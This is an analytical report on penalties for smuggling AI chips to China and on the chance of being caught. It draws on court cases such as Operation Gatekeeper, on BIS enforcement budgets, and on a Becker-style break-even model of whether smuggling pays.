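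A person's role changes the offence level. Someone who organised a scheme with five or more participants gets four extra levels and loses the reduction for a clean record, so in the national security column he would face 70–87 months even after a guilty plea. A minor participant, perhaps a packer or someone paid to sign papers, would face 30–37 months or less. A money laundering conviction usually adds two levels, which raises the bottom of the range by about nine months for the first offender in the table.

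None of these figures comes near 20 years. Hsu may have gained little from pleading guilty to a charge with a 10-year maximum, because judges can use section 2M5.1 for smuggling convictions too, and even an organiser's range ends well below 10 years.

Cooperation can lower the sentence much further. If a defendant gives substantial help against other people, prosecutors can ask the judge to go below the range, and the reduction has no fixed limit. Small actors often have useful information, because a broker knows both the buyer and the supplier. The first member of a network to be caught may therefore get a light sentence.

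### What judges have done

The Los Angeles sentence was about a third of the minimum in the national security range. It would fall well within the 10–16 month range for offense level 12. The length alone doesn't show whether the judge used the lower base level or used the higher one and then went far below its range.

A federal prison sentence of a year and a day is shorter in practice than one of exactly a year. Prisoners can earn up to 54 days off per year for good behaviour, but only on terms of more than a year. Someone sentenced to a year and a day can therefore leave after a little over ten months.

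Few other AI chip sentences are available for comparison, so the best evidence comes from people who exported other controlled goods. The case involving the most similar goods is that of Yi-Chi Shih, a Los Angeles electrical engineer who conspired to send chips with military uses to China. He got 63 months in prison, a $300,000 fine and an order to pay $362,698 in restitution to the tax authorities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison*. His sentence also covered convictions for mail and wire fraud. His associate Kiet Mai pleaded guilty to smuggling and got 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's announcement about Shih.

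Jiang Yan, a Shenzhen man who tried to buy and export chips used in military satellites and missiles, was sentenced to about 12 months, which he had already served (Justice Department's *Citizen of China Who Attempted Illegal Export of Advanced Military Computer Chips*). Two people in a Florida scheme to obtain laboratory products by fraud and export them to China got longer terms. Gregory Muñoz, the company insider, was sentenced to 18 months and forfeited $100,000, and the court later cut his co-conspirator Pen Yu's sentence from 43 months to 30 (Justice Department's *Company Insider Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*).

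The remaining cases in the comparison involve exports to Russia and exports of weapons. Bence Horvath got 31 months in prison for conspiring to send military-grade radios to Russian government users (Justice Department's *Hungarian-Spanish Citizen Sentenced in Scheme to Export U.S. Military-Grade Radios*). A Houston judge sentenced Hassan Al Gharawi to 63 months for his role in a conspiracy to smuggle firearms to Iraq (Justice Department's *Sugar Land man sentenced for role in conspiracy involving smuggling firearms*). Shenghua Wen got the longest term. He shipped weapons to North Korea on the instructions of its officials and received about $2 million from them, according to MCAC's *Chinese National Sentenced for Acting at North Korea’s Direction to Export Firearms*.

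| Defendant | Goods, with money involved where known | Role | Plea or trial | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles defendant, sentenced June 2026 | AI chips, China | Conspirator | – | 1 year and 1 day |
| Jiang Yan, sentenced around the end of 2016 | Military chips, China | Buyer | Plea | About 12 months |
| Kiet Mai, pleaded December 2018 | Chips with military uses, China | Associate | Plea | 18 months' probation, $5,000 fine |
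| Yi-Chi Shih, convicted July 2019 | Chips with military uses, China | Ran the front company | Trial | 63 months, $300,000 fine |
| Gregory Muñoz, pleaded May 2024 | Laboratory products, China; $100,000 proceeds | Company insider | Plea | 18 months |
| Pen Yu, pleaded May 2024 | Laboratory products, China | Co-conspirator | Plea | 43 months, later 30 |
| Shenghua Wen, pleaded June 2025 | Weapons, North Korea; $2 million received | Shipper | Plea | 96 months |
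| Bence Horvath, pleaded June 2025 | Military radios, Russia | Conspirator | Plea | 31 months |
| Hassan Al Gharawi, convicted October 2025 | Firearms, Iraq | Conspirator | Trial | 63 months, $5,000 fine |

Everyone in the table who got more than four years either lost at trial or sent weapons to North Korea. The other sentences ranged from probation to 43 months. Wen's case came from the same federal district as the Los Angeles chip case, but his sentence was eight times as long, so judges evidently care a lot about what the goods are and who receives them. They probably find an AI chip sold to a commercial data centre in China less alarming than a rifle sent to North Korea, whichever policymakers consider more important.

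One to three years in prison seems a reasonable guess for someone with no record who pleads guilty to diverting AI chips and doesn't cooperate. The guidelines recommend slightly more if judges use the higher base level, while actual sentences have tended to be slightly shorter. An organiser, or anyone who goes to trial, would probably get more.

This estimate is rough because the sample is small and lopsided. Prosecutors like to publicise long sentences, and light ones are easy to miss. Mai's probation, for example, is mentioned in one line of an announcement about someone else. The sample may therefore overstate the typical penalty. But it may also understate current penalties for smuggling AI chips, because the cases span a decade and prosecutors may now seek harsher penalties in AI chip cases, which the government considers important.

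### Cases still open

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants in five AI chip prosecutions at the start of December 2026. Cases like these have yet to produce most of the evidence that would improve the penalty estimate.

Hsu's sentence would be especially useful because he owned a small company, admitted to a very large scheme and pleaded guilty early. The court first scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but it is unclear from public reports whether the hearing took place. Yuan and Fanyue Gong, the other two men charged over that network, had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China covered the case.

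Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors want it, and his sentencing is set for September 2027. If he testifies, his sentence will be better evidence of how much cooperation reduces a penalty than of the usual penalty for brokering a diversion. Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant remains at large in Taiwan.

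Several newer cases are at an earlier stage. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English over an alleged plan to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them through Thailand (Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). The technology company owner arrested in October over $300 million of servers faces three counts (Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The guilty plea that Axelbank reported from Tampa in December should eventually lead to a sentence for a scheme of about $4 million, which is much closer to what a typical small actor could manage.

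Convictions aren't certain either. In one of the five prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed, a judge excluded key evidence. An estimate based only on sentenced defendants leaves out those who went free, so the average penalty for being caught must be somewhat lower than the average sentence.

### Detention, deportation and other losses

A defendant can spend years in custody before being sentenced. Greece extradited a Bulgarian man named Dimitrov to Texas in August 2024 to face charges of illegally exporting sensitive US technology. He had spent 38 months in custody by the time a judge sentenced him to time served, according to the Justice Department (2026). That is longer than most of the prison terms in the table.

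Courts treat defendants very differently at this stage. Hsu stayed free on bond after his plea, while Yuan and Gong were in custody in December 2025. Geng got out on a $250,000 bond two days after he surrendered, but the judge held Yang until at least a detention hearing the following week. Sun is under home detention in New York, with two of his Taiwanese bank accounts frozen. Defendants with foreign ties are more likely to stay in jail because judges worry they will flee, and brokers in this trade often have such ties.

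Non-citizens also risk deportation, and naturalised citizens can too. Geng is a permanent resident, and Yang had overstayed her visa. In the Tampa case, two of the four defendants are Chinese nationals, one of them on a student visa, according to the Justice Department. Hsu is a naturalised citizen, and CyberScoop reports that his plea agreement warns of possible denaturalisation and deportation. Deportation could easily be worse than a year in prison for a person with a home, a business and children in Texas, but it would matter far less to someone who had always planned to take the money back to China.

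BIS can also bar a convicted exporter from handling US exports for up to ten years. That would hurt a licensed reseller far more than a broker who deals only in banned chips.

### Why corporate fines don't transfer

Large companies have received the largest export penalties. In February 2026 BIS announced that Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, would pay about $252 million for shipping roughly $126 million of equipment without licences through South Korea to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows.

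Cadence, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiracy over sales to a Chinese military university. The Justice Department announced criminal penalties of nearly $118 million, and BIS announced a civil penalty of more than $95 million. Because each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, the total came to a little over $140 million, about three times the value of the sales, which was roughly $45 million.

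Both companies could afford the penalty. Applied Materials sells about $28 billion of products a year, so its penalty equaled about three days of revenue. But the penalty was at least twice what the company had earned from the shipments, and it had no practical way to avoid paying. A manager at a similar company who learns of the case has a clear financial reason to spend more on compliance.

Under the same rule, BIS could in principle demand $320 million from the one-man company Hao Global, twice the $160 million of chips in its case and more than BIS got from Applied Materials. It would have almost no chance of collecting. The US Attorney described Hao Global as having practically no assets or resources, according to KEDT (2025), a public radio station in South Texas. In the criminal case, the company faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain and a term of probation. Probation would have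 very little effect on Hao Global because, unlike Cadence, it may have no future business to supervise.

Under the sentencing guidelines, if a company operated mainly for a criminal purpose, the judge is supposed to set the fine high enough to take all its net assets. That could be a severe punishment for a drug ring's cash-rich front company, but if a shell company's owner has already moved the money out, the rule calls for a fine close to zero.

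Prosecutors can charge the shell company's owner personally, as they did with Hsu, and a court can order him to forfeit what he made. Whether he pays depends on how much money investigators can find. In Operation Gatekeeper, which caught Hsu, investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, but the Department of Justice does not say how much of that was his. Fines on individuals have been small by comparison, and two of the three in the table were $5,000. A broker who made a $400,000 profit on a shipment and hid it well would barely notice a $5,000 fine, so his penalty would be almost entirely prison, time in custody before sentencing and, if he isn't a citizen, deportation.

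## Estimating the chance of being caught

A year or two in prison deters a broker only if he thinks he might be caught. The number of prosecutions alone doesn't show how likely that is, because it also depends on how many smugglers there are. If prosecutions double, investigators may be catching twice as large a share of smugglers, or there may be twice as many smugglers, each facing the same risk as before.

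The count of cases is also out of date. In one recent case, BIS received the tip in early 2024, but prosecutors didn't file charges until March 2026. Someone deciding now whether to ship chips faces the investigators of 2026 and 2027, while the cases in court mostly reflect earlier investigations. Cases can also vary in size, from dozens of completed shipments to a single order that never left the seller.

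### Caught value as a share of smuggled value

A better approach is to divide the value of the chips in known cases by the value of all smuggled chips. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, added up four US cases and got roughly $974 million. That total includes only $510 million from the Supermicro case, the value of the hardware Dennis describes as forwarded to China. Including all $2.5 billion of servers in that case raises the total to just under $3 billion.

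Prosecutors have brought charges over 6 to 18 percent of the chips smuggled, by value, based on Epoch AI's resale estimate. That estimate starts from the number of vendors in China and puts the total at 700,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $16 billion at the $23,000 per chip that Hao Global agreed to pay Lenovo. Epoch's final estimate of all smuggling is less suitable here because it rests partly on an assumed detection rate, so any share calculated from it would partly reflect that assumption.

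The share seized is much smaller. Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation that caught Hao Global's owner, seized more than $50 million of hardware and cash, and agents in the Janford case stopped goods probably worth about $3 million. Together, these amounts are about a third of 1 percent of $16 billion. The share charged is a better guide to risk for a smuggler whose customers pay in advance.

The 6 to 18 percent range could easily be wrong by a factor of two because the amount smuggled is so uncertain. It may be too high because the California case over $300 million of servers dates from October 2026 and may include chips shipped after the period Epoch's estimate covers. On the other hand, the total leaves out sealed cases and foreign prosecutions. In August 2026, for example, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China.

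The Supermicro case makes up most of the total value charged, which is the main problem with applying that total to small actors. Without that case, the value charged drops to about $464 million. Small actors may have organised 10 to 60 percent of all smuggling, so prosecutors have brought charges over between 5 and 29 percent of what those actors smuggled.

### Shipments completed before a scheme fails

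The known cases also give some idea of how many shipments get through before one exposes the scheme. Suppose each shipment has the same chance *p* of exposing it, regardless of what happened to earlier ones. The chance that *k* shipments get through and the next one exposes the scheme is then (1 − *p*)ᵏ × *p*. This outcome is most likely when *p* is 1/(*k* + 1).

Hao Global completed one shipment before agents stopped the next, so its rate of being caught was 50 percent per shipment. The Janford group allegedly completed two before its first failure, a rate of 33 percent. ALX Solutions allegedly sent at least 21 before its founders were arrested, a rate of less than 5 percent. Counting each scheme up to its first failure, the three had three failures in 27 shipments, or 11 percent.

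That rate is almost certainly too high, because the sample includes only schemes that were caught. It leaves out smugglers who quit before being detected and those who are still operating. If there were four undetected smugglers for each of the three known schemes, and each made five shipments, the total would be 87 shipments and the rate would fall to 3.4 percent. Nobody knows how many undetected smugglers there are.

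The two approaches give similar answers in the same units. When investigators break up a scheme, they can often bring charges over its earlier shipments too, so the share of smuggled value that leads to charges is roughly the chance that a whole scheme fails. If a typical scheme has five shipments, a 6 to 18 percent chance of failure is about 1 to 4 percent per shipment. For a small smuggler, about 2 to 5 percent per shipment seems a reasonable guess, and 11 percent is probably near the upper limit.

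Even a low risk adds up for someone who keeps shipping:

| Chance per shipment | After 1 shipment | After 5 shipments | After 20 shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |

These figures assume that shipments are independent, which they aren't. A careful smuggler's twentieth shipment may be less likely to be caught than a careless smuggler's first, and a freight company that becomes suspicious raises the risk for every shipment it handles. Smugglers can also be caught after the chips arrive. The complaint against ALX's founders covers conduct going back almost three years.

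### Operation Gatekeeper

The Hao Global case is the best-documented example of how investigators catch a small company, and of how many chances they can miss before they do. Alan Hao Hsu's company had been dormant since 2014 when it began placing large orders in October 2024, according to Click2Houston. Its first purchase from Lenovo was 60 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that holds up to eight chips, so this was probably 480 H100s. The Wire China found in the court documents that Hsu had told Lenovo's compliance staff the chips were for a user in the United States. The buyer was actually a company in Shenzhen.

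In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong without being stopped. Lenovo thought it had made a domestic sale, so it had no foreign customer to investigate. It could still have asked why a company with no recent business needed $10.8 million of AI hardware.

The second order was much larger. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards costing $55.6 million. This time he said the end user was an AI company in Thailand. He tried to export the first 32 boards through Atlanta in February, but BIS agents detained the shipment. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the shipping information was incorrect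 and misclassified the goods.

Hsu lost a shipment but remained free. He began sending chips through a network of warehouses around New York, and in mid-March his company scheduled another pickup from the same supplier, according to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), the BIS affidavit against Fanyue Gong. The affidavit refers only to a Houston company, but the details match Hao Global. Agents may have let the sales continue so that they could follow the chips, or perhaps nobody warned Lenovo.

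Gong allegedly hired workers to disguise the chips as ordinary parts at the warehouses. He has pleaded not guilty. From 12 March to at least 13 May, a New York freight company filed export papers with similar false descriptions for shipments to Canada. These filings went into a government database, but agents apparently didn't search it for the company until May. Before then, they may have had no reason to single out the company among thousands of others.

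The breakthrough came on 10 May, when someone told agents about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, bound for China. The same day, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse, who said that 14 pallets were already there and 26 more were on the way. It is unclear whether the representative made the report. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that someone had reported the chips "out of the goodness of their heart".

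Two days later an undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse. He watched two workers covering up Nvidia labels, and one told him in Mandarin that this was for "export purposes". On 13 May agents removed the goods, which they valued at more than $30 million. Not all of the goods were Hsu's. Papers in the warehouse showed that some came from other sellers, including a retailer in Massachusetts.

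The intended recipients thought the undercover agent was a thief. A man working with the buyers offered the agent $1 million to return the goods if his side could inspect them first, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the BIS affidavit against Benlin Yuan. On 27 May six inspectors opened the boxes and checked the contents against an inventory while agents watched. Yuan, who has also pleaded not guilty, allegedly arranged the inspection. The buyers' side then wired $1 million to a bank account the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS openly detained the chips.

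Besides the chips, the ruse gave investigators the names of six inspectors, a bank payment and a lawyer's business card, all of which the buyers' side sent in two weeks. Agents also arrested Hsu that month, according to KEDT.

Investigators traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to Hao Global, some of it sent through accounts in other countries. At least $1.5 million came directly from the Hong Kong logistics company. These records helped identify the real customers. No public account of the case credits a bank with starting the investigation, but a bank could have done so, since banks' reports of suspicious payments are confidential.

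Click2Houston reports that about $50 million of chips reached China and that investigators kept another $100 million from leaving. Investigators may have stopped less than the two-thirds these figures imply, because some of the $100 million may be chips that Lenovo never handed over. The two sums add up to roughly the $160 million of chips that Hsu agreed to buy, but according to the affidavits, he actually bought $60 million or more. If he bought close to $60 million, most of the chips he received reached China.

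The risk also depended on where people were. Agents arrested Gong in New York and arrested Yuan, who lives in Canada, in Virginia. The affidavit against Yuan describes five unnamed co-conspirators with ties to companies in China and Hong Kong, but the Department of Justice listed no charges against them when it announced the case. An average detection probability therefore overstates the risk for an organiser who stays in Shenzhen and understates it for the person who signs for the goods in Texas.

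### How other cases came to light

The March 2026 charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English concern a scheme that is not alleged to have delivered any chips. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a California hardware company in October 2023. He placed the order, worth about $170 million, on behalf of a firm in Thailand. He certified that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

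English then asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about its compliance review. The seller pointed out that Zheng's company was based in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip maker also tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale collapsed. In April, English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company, but that attempt also failed.

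In early 2024, someone anonymously emailed BIS screenshots of the group's correspondence, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The main evidence came in February 2026, when border officers at Newark airport stopped Kelly on his way back from Rome and took his phone and laptop. The phone allegedly held a group chat called "GPU Partnership", in which the three discussed getting servers to China through Thailand. Prosecutors filed charges five weeks later.

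Nvidia told CRN that the case proves its checks work, and the checks do seem to have kept the chips out of the group's hands. But they didn't stop the group from trying again within months. The prosecution depended on a tip and a phone search. For a smuggler, this is the worst outcome in any of the cases, because he faces prison without making any money.

| Case | What first exposed it | Evidence gathered later |
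|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Detention in Atlanta, then a report about a warehouse | Undercover operation, bank transfers, group chats |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Anonymous email to BIS | Seller's emails, phone searched at the border |
| ALX Solutions | Unclear | Shipping and payment records, phones |
| Supermicro | Unclear | Secret preparations caught on a recording |
| "William" and "Mike" | Interviews with journalists | – |

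When the origin of a criminal case is public, the case usually began because someone gave investigators information. Export paperwork exposed one Hao Global shipment, but investigators needed a report from a person to reach the warehouse. Payment records and phones became useful later, when investigators had a suspect and needed to prove what he knew. Journalists have also found brokers who are not known to have been exposed by a tip or inspection, but newspaper coverage under a false name does not penalize a broker.

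This pattern favours the smallest operators. The workers in the New York warehouses received instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members, and any of them could have gone to the authorities, as could the truckers, the landlord and the freight company's staff. Far fewer people could report a broker who has one customer and one freight handler.

### What BIS has to work with

A tip raises the chance of being caught only if someone follows it up. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee in July that BIS's enforcement officials have more cases and leads than they can handle. An agency head asking for money has an incentive to say this, but the two-year gap between the tip and the phone search in the March 2026 case makes it plausible.

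| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Whole BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |

The enforcement figures come from Kessler and the bureau's totals from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The fiscal 2026 column, which covers the year ending September 30, 2026, is the latest confirmed appropriation. The fiscal 2027 request includes 290 more agents.

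BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, so its budget rose by 40 percent in a year. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that the bureau had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025. If the 25 officials Kessler counts do the same job, that number has doubled.

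BIS's enforcement staff is still small for the job. A former senior BIS agent told Export Compliance Daily that most field offices have 10 to 12 agents covering several states (*Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement*, 2025). Those agents also have to enforce all of BIS's other export controls, including those on Russia and Iran.

Some of the 299 positions may be empty. The Wire China describes a steady exodus of BIS employees since the start of 2025, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration forced out two officials who worked on restricting China's technology. There is no public count of how many experienced investigators have left. That number matters more here than the number of positions, because a new agent can't immediately run an undercover operation in Mandarin. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress,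 found that BIS has no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

Officials abroad carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient listed in the paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes these checks as a critical element of the bureau's work. In the early 2020s the bureau did somewhat more than a thousand a year, across all kinds of goods. If each of the 25 officials now abroad did one a week, the total would be about 1,250 a year. Even if a fifth of those were for AI chips, that would be 250 visits, and many would probably be to large data centres.

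A small smuggler can also avoid end-use checks entirely. Hao Global's first shipment could not have led to one, because on paper the chips never left the United States. Even when inspectors do visit, they may not detect the smuggling. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that inspectors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025 without realising that they were looking at dummies.

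US intelligence agencies might know about smuggling networks that BIS doesn't, but BIS has limited access to their intelligence. CNAS's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) describes their cooperation with BIS as ad hoc and argues that BIS needs more secure facilities and classified workstations. It recommends placing intelligence staff alongside BIS's lawyers and technical experts. This would probably help most against the overseas organisers and front companies that domestic tips are least likely to expose.

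It is hard to predict how much the requested money would raise the risk for small smugglers. If detection rose in proportion to the number of positions, a 3 percent chance of being caught per shipment would become about 7 percent, and the chance of being caught at least once over five shipments would rise from 14 to 29 percent. This estimate is optimistic because new agents take time to train and might not work on small cases.

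Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). He may well be right, but only if the agents pursue companies that can pay. Kessler named four landmark cases in his testimony. Three were corporate penalties totaling $383 million, and the fourth was the indictment in the multibillion-dollar Supermicro scheme. An agent who spends a year catching a broker with 50 chips and no assets to collect won't bring in much money, so an agency that has to justify its budget through fines will be tempted to leave such brokers alone.

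### What smugglers think the risk is

A would-be smuggler doesn't know any of these probabilities, so he acts on his own estimate of the risk, which may be badly wrong. Messages from March 2024 are now part of the case against Zheng. In them, he allegedly told Kelly to remove any mention of China from a message to possible partners because it would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly pointed out that others had already heard something similar, Zheng replied, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence". He had evidently thought about getting caught and decided the risk was small.

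English seems to have been more worried. Prosecutors say he asked in the same group chat for a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on, because he could not risk losing his partnership with the server supplier, but placed the order anyway.

Experience tends to make smugglers overconfident. If the true risk is 5 percent per shipment, 77 percent of people who make five shipments will never have any trouble. They will tell their friends that the business is safe, while the people who get caught are in custody or cooperating with prosecutors and have good reasons to keep quiet. Hsu had trouble in Atlanta, but he was still free and buying chips a month later, so he might reasonably have concluded that the worst likely outcome was losing a shipment.

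Secret investigations can keep the perceived risk of being caught low. For two weeks, the buyers in the New Jersey case blamed a thief for their missing chips and went on making plans to recover them. As soon as BIS took the goods openly on 28 May, one member of a group chat told the others to dissolve it and "delete everyone". Prosecutors did not announce the case until December, which gave agents time to build their cases against Gong and Yuan. But during those six months, other smugglers could have gone on shipping without knowing that anyone had been arrested.

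## Calculating whether the risk pays

Most economic research on deterrence starts from a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968 (reprinted in *Crime and Punishment*, Becker 1974). The model treats crime as a choice under risk. A person commits an offence if he expects it to leave him better off than spending his time and money another way. On this view, someone can turn to crime because his benefits and costs differ from other people's, even if his motives are ordinary.

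For a single offence, Becker wrote the expected utility (how well off the person expects to be, averaged over the possible outcomes) as:

EU = *p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*)

Here *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* is the income from the offence, including any psychological reward, and *f* is the punishment converted into money. *U* turns money into well-being and reflects the person's attitude to risk. Someone who dislikes risk will refuse some gambles that make money on average, while someone who enjoys it will accept some that lose money on average. Only the average amount of money matters to someone indifferent to risk, which makes the calculation much simpler.

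### The break-even probability

Becker's formula needs two changes to fit a small chip smuggler. Becker's offender keeps *Y* even after a conviction, but a smuggler will often lose his gain, because agents seize the goods before the customer has paid in full or because a court orders forfeiture. A fine also can't cost anyone more than he owns. With those changes, the expected profit of a smuggler who is indifferent to risk is:

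expected profit = (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × (*K* + min(*F*, *W*) + *vM*)

This comes to zero when:

break-even *p* = *G* / (*G* + *K* + min(*F*, *W*) + *vM*)

The crime pays on average if the real probability is lower than this, and loses money if it is higher.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The chance that the authorities catch and punish him, over the same period that *G* covers |
| *G* | His gain if he succeeds, after costs and beyond what he would have earned lawfully |
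| *K* | His own money tied up in the goods, which he loses if agents seize them |
| *F* | The fine |
| *W* | The rest of his wealth, as far as a court can reach it |
| min(*F*, *W*) | The smaller of the fine and that wealth, which is what he actually pays |
| *M* | The months he actually spends in custody |
| *v* | The amount he would pay to avoid one month in custody |

*v* is the hardest term to estimate. Becker counted the cost of prison as lost earnings plus the value a person places on his freedom and on what he can't buy in prison, so the same sentence costs a higher earner more.

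Suppose a broker stands to gain $300,000 using only his customer's money. He has $200,000 of his own. If convicted, he would face a fine larger than that and twelve months in prison, with each month counted as a $20,000 loss.

| Illustrative case | Calculation (thousands of dollars) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months in prison, no money of his own at risk | 300 / (300 + 0 + 200 + 240) | 41% |
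| Twenty-four months in prison | 300 / (300 + 0 + 200 + 480) | 31% |
| Twelve months, with $500,000 of his own money at risk | 300 / (300 + 500 + 200 + 240) | 24% |

Having to put up $500,000 himself changes the broker's decision more than a second year in prison does. But all three results depend heavily on *v*, which nobody has measured for smugglers. In the first case, the break-even probability would be 54 percent if he valued a month of freedom at $5,000, and 18 percent if he valued it at $100,000. The results also depend on whether he loses the gain. If he has hidden the $300,000 well enough to spend it after his release, he can accept a 68 percent chance of capture.

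The formula leaves out conscience, so it can't describe people who would refuse to smuggle at any price. It also leaves out stigma, legal fees, the loss of a reseller's right to sell a manufacturer's products, and deportation. These can be larger than the terms it includes. If the broker in the first case were a permanent resident who would pay $500,000 to avoid deportation, his break-even probability would drop to 24 percent, the same as if he had paid for the chips with his own money.

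The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that a smuggler's losses all happen at once. Alan Hao Hsu was buying more chips within weeks of losing a shipment in Atlanta, so a seizure can cost a smuggler *K* and nothing else. Someone who finances his own shipments is therefore more likely to lose his money than to go to prison.

### From one shipment to twenty

A 5 percent risk per shipment adds up to about 64 percent over twenty shipments. The broker's 41 percent break-even applies to a single gain of $300,000, but twenty shipments would bring in $6 million. If he lost all of that when caught, his break-even for the whole scheme would be 93 percent, so the scheme would still pay on average at a 64 percent risk.

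He can also stop at any point. If his past profits are safely hidden, each new shipment is a fresh gamble with a 5 percent risk and a 41 percent break-even, so he has no financial reason to ever stop. If investigators could find and take everything he has made so far, every success would add to what he could lose on the next trip. He should then send another shipment only while his accumulated profits are below:

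*G* × (1 − *p*) / *p* − (*K* + min(*F*, *W*) + *vM*)

At 5 percent per shipment this comes to $5.26 million, so he would stop after 18 shipments. At 10 percent he would stop after eight. Cumulative risk gives a rational smuggler a reason to stop only if capture would cost him his earlier profits.

### How real cases compare

Prosecutors have brought charges over roughly 5 to 29 percent of what small actors smuggled, and the risk for a single shipment is probably 2 to 5 percent. The table below compares these ranges with break-even probabilities for four kinds of participant. The gains are rough estimates based on reported cases. The first three participants are assumed to have $200,000 of other wealth, lose all of it to the fine, and serve two years in prison, with each month counted as a $20,000 loss. The warehouse worker is assumed to have $10,000 and serve one year, with each month counted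 as a $5,000 loss.

| Participant | Gain | Own money at risk | Break-even | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker taking 1% of a $120 million order | $1.2 million | None | 64% | 5–29% |
| One of four equal partners in a $3.9 million scheme | $195,000 | None | 22% | 5–29% |
| Reseller who buys 100 chips himself | $400,000 | $2.36 million | 12% | 2–5% |
| Warehouse worker, for one shipment | $1,000 | None | 1.4% | Unknown |

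For the broker, the expected profit from smuggling far outweighs the expected penalty, even at the top of the risk range. For the partner, who resembles the defendants in the Tampa case, the answer is unclear because his break-even point falls inside the range. He would risk ruin for less than $200,000, and modestly better enforcement could make his expected loss larger than his expected gain.

The reseller is close to breaking even because his own money is at stake, and the punishment hardly matters to him. Without any fine or prison term, his break-even risk would be 14 percent instead of 12. He still comes out ahead on average at a risk of 2 to 5 percent, but a few early seizures could bankrupt him.

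A worker paid $1,000 probably faces much less risk than the broker. If the risks were similar, he should refuse the job. None of the people who relabelled the goods are among the three men charged in Operation Gatekeeper, and a worker who doesn't know that the exports are illegal won't consider the risk of punishment.

### The judgment-proof problem

Becker pointed out that catching people is expensive. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can catch half as many, punish each twice as hard, and get the same deterrence for less money. Taken to its limit, this argument favours very rare and very heavy punishment. But it only works if the government can keep increasing the punishment, which it can't do with fines on small smugglers.

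*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed this limit for people who cause accidents. A person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses everything either way. The term min(*F*, *W*) has the same effect in the break-even formula. If a broker with $200,000 is considering a $2.3 million shipment of chips, Congress could raise BIS's maximum penalty from twice the transaction value to ten times without changing his decision.

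Courts have often set fines well below *W*. Two of the three fines on individuals in comparable export cases were $5,000. With a fine of that size, the broker in the first example has a break-even probability of 55 percent, compared with 41 percent if the court took all $200,000. Larger fines could therefore still deter people who have savings, a house or a business, as long as courts imposed and collected them. They would not help deter a shell company, because its *W* is close to zero.

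Once a fine has reached its limit, any further deterrence has to come from prison. The table shows how long a sentence would have to be for the $300,000 scheme to break even if the fine took all of the broker's $200,000.

| Chance of being caught | Prison time needed |
|---|---|
| 6% | 225 months |
| 10% | 125 months |
| 18% | 58 months |
| 29% | 27 months |

If the chance of detection is 6 percent, the broker would have to serve almost 19 years for the penalty to deter him, which is close to the legal maximum of 20. At 29 percent, a little over two years would be enough, which is within the one to three years that a first offender can probably expect. Whether sentences are long enough to deter smuggling therefore depends mostly on the chance of detection.

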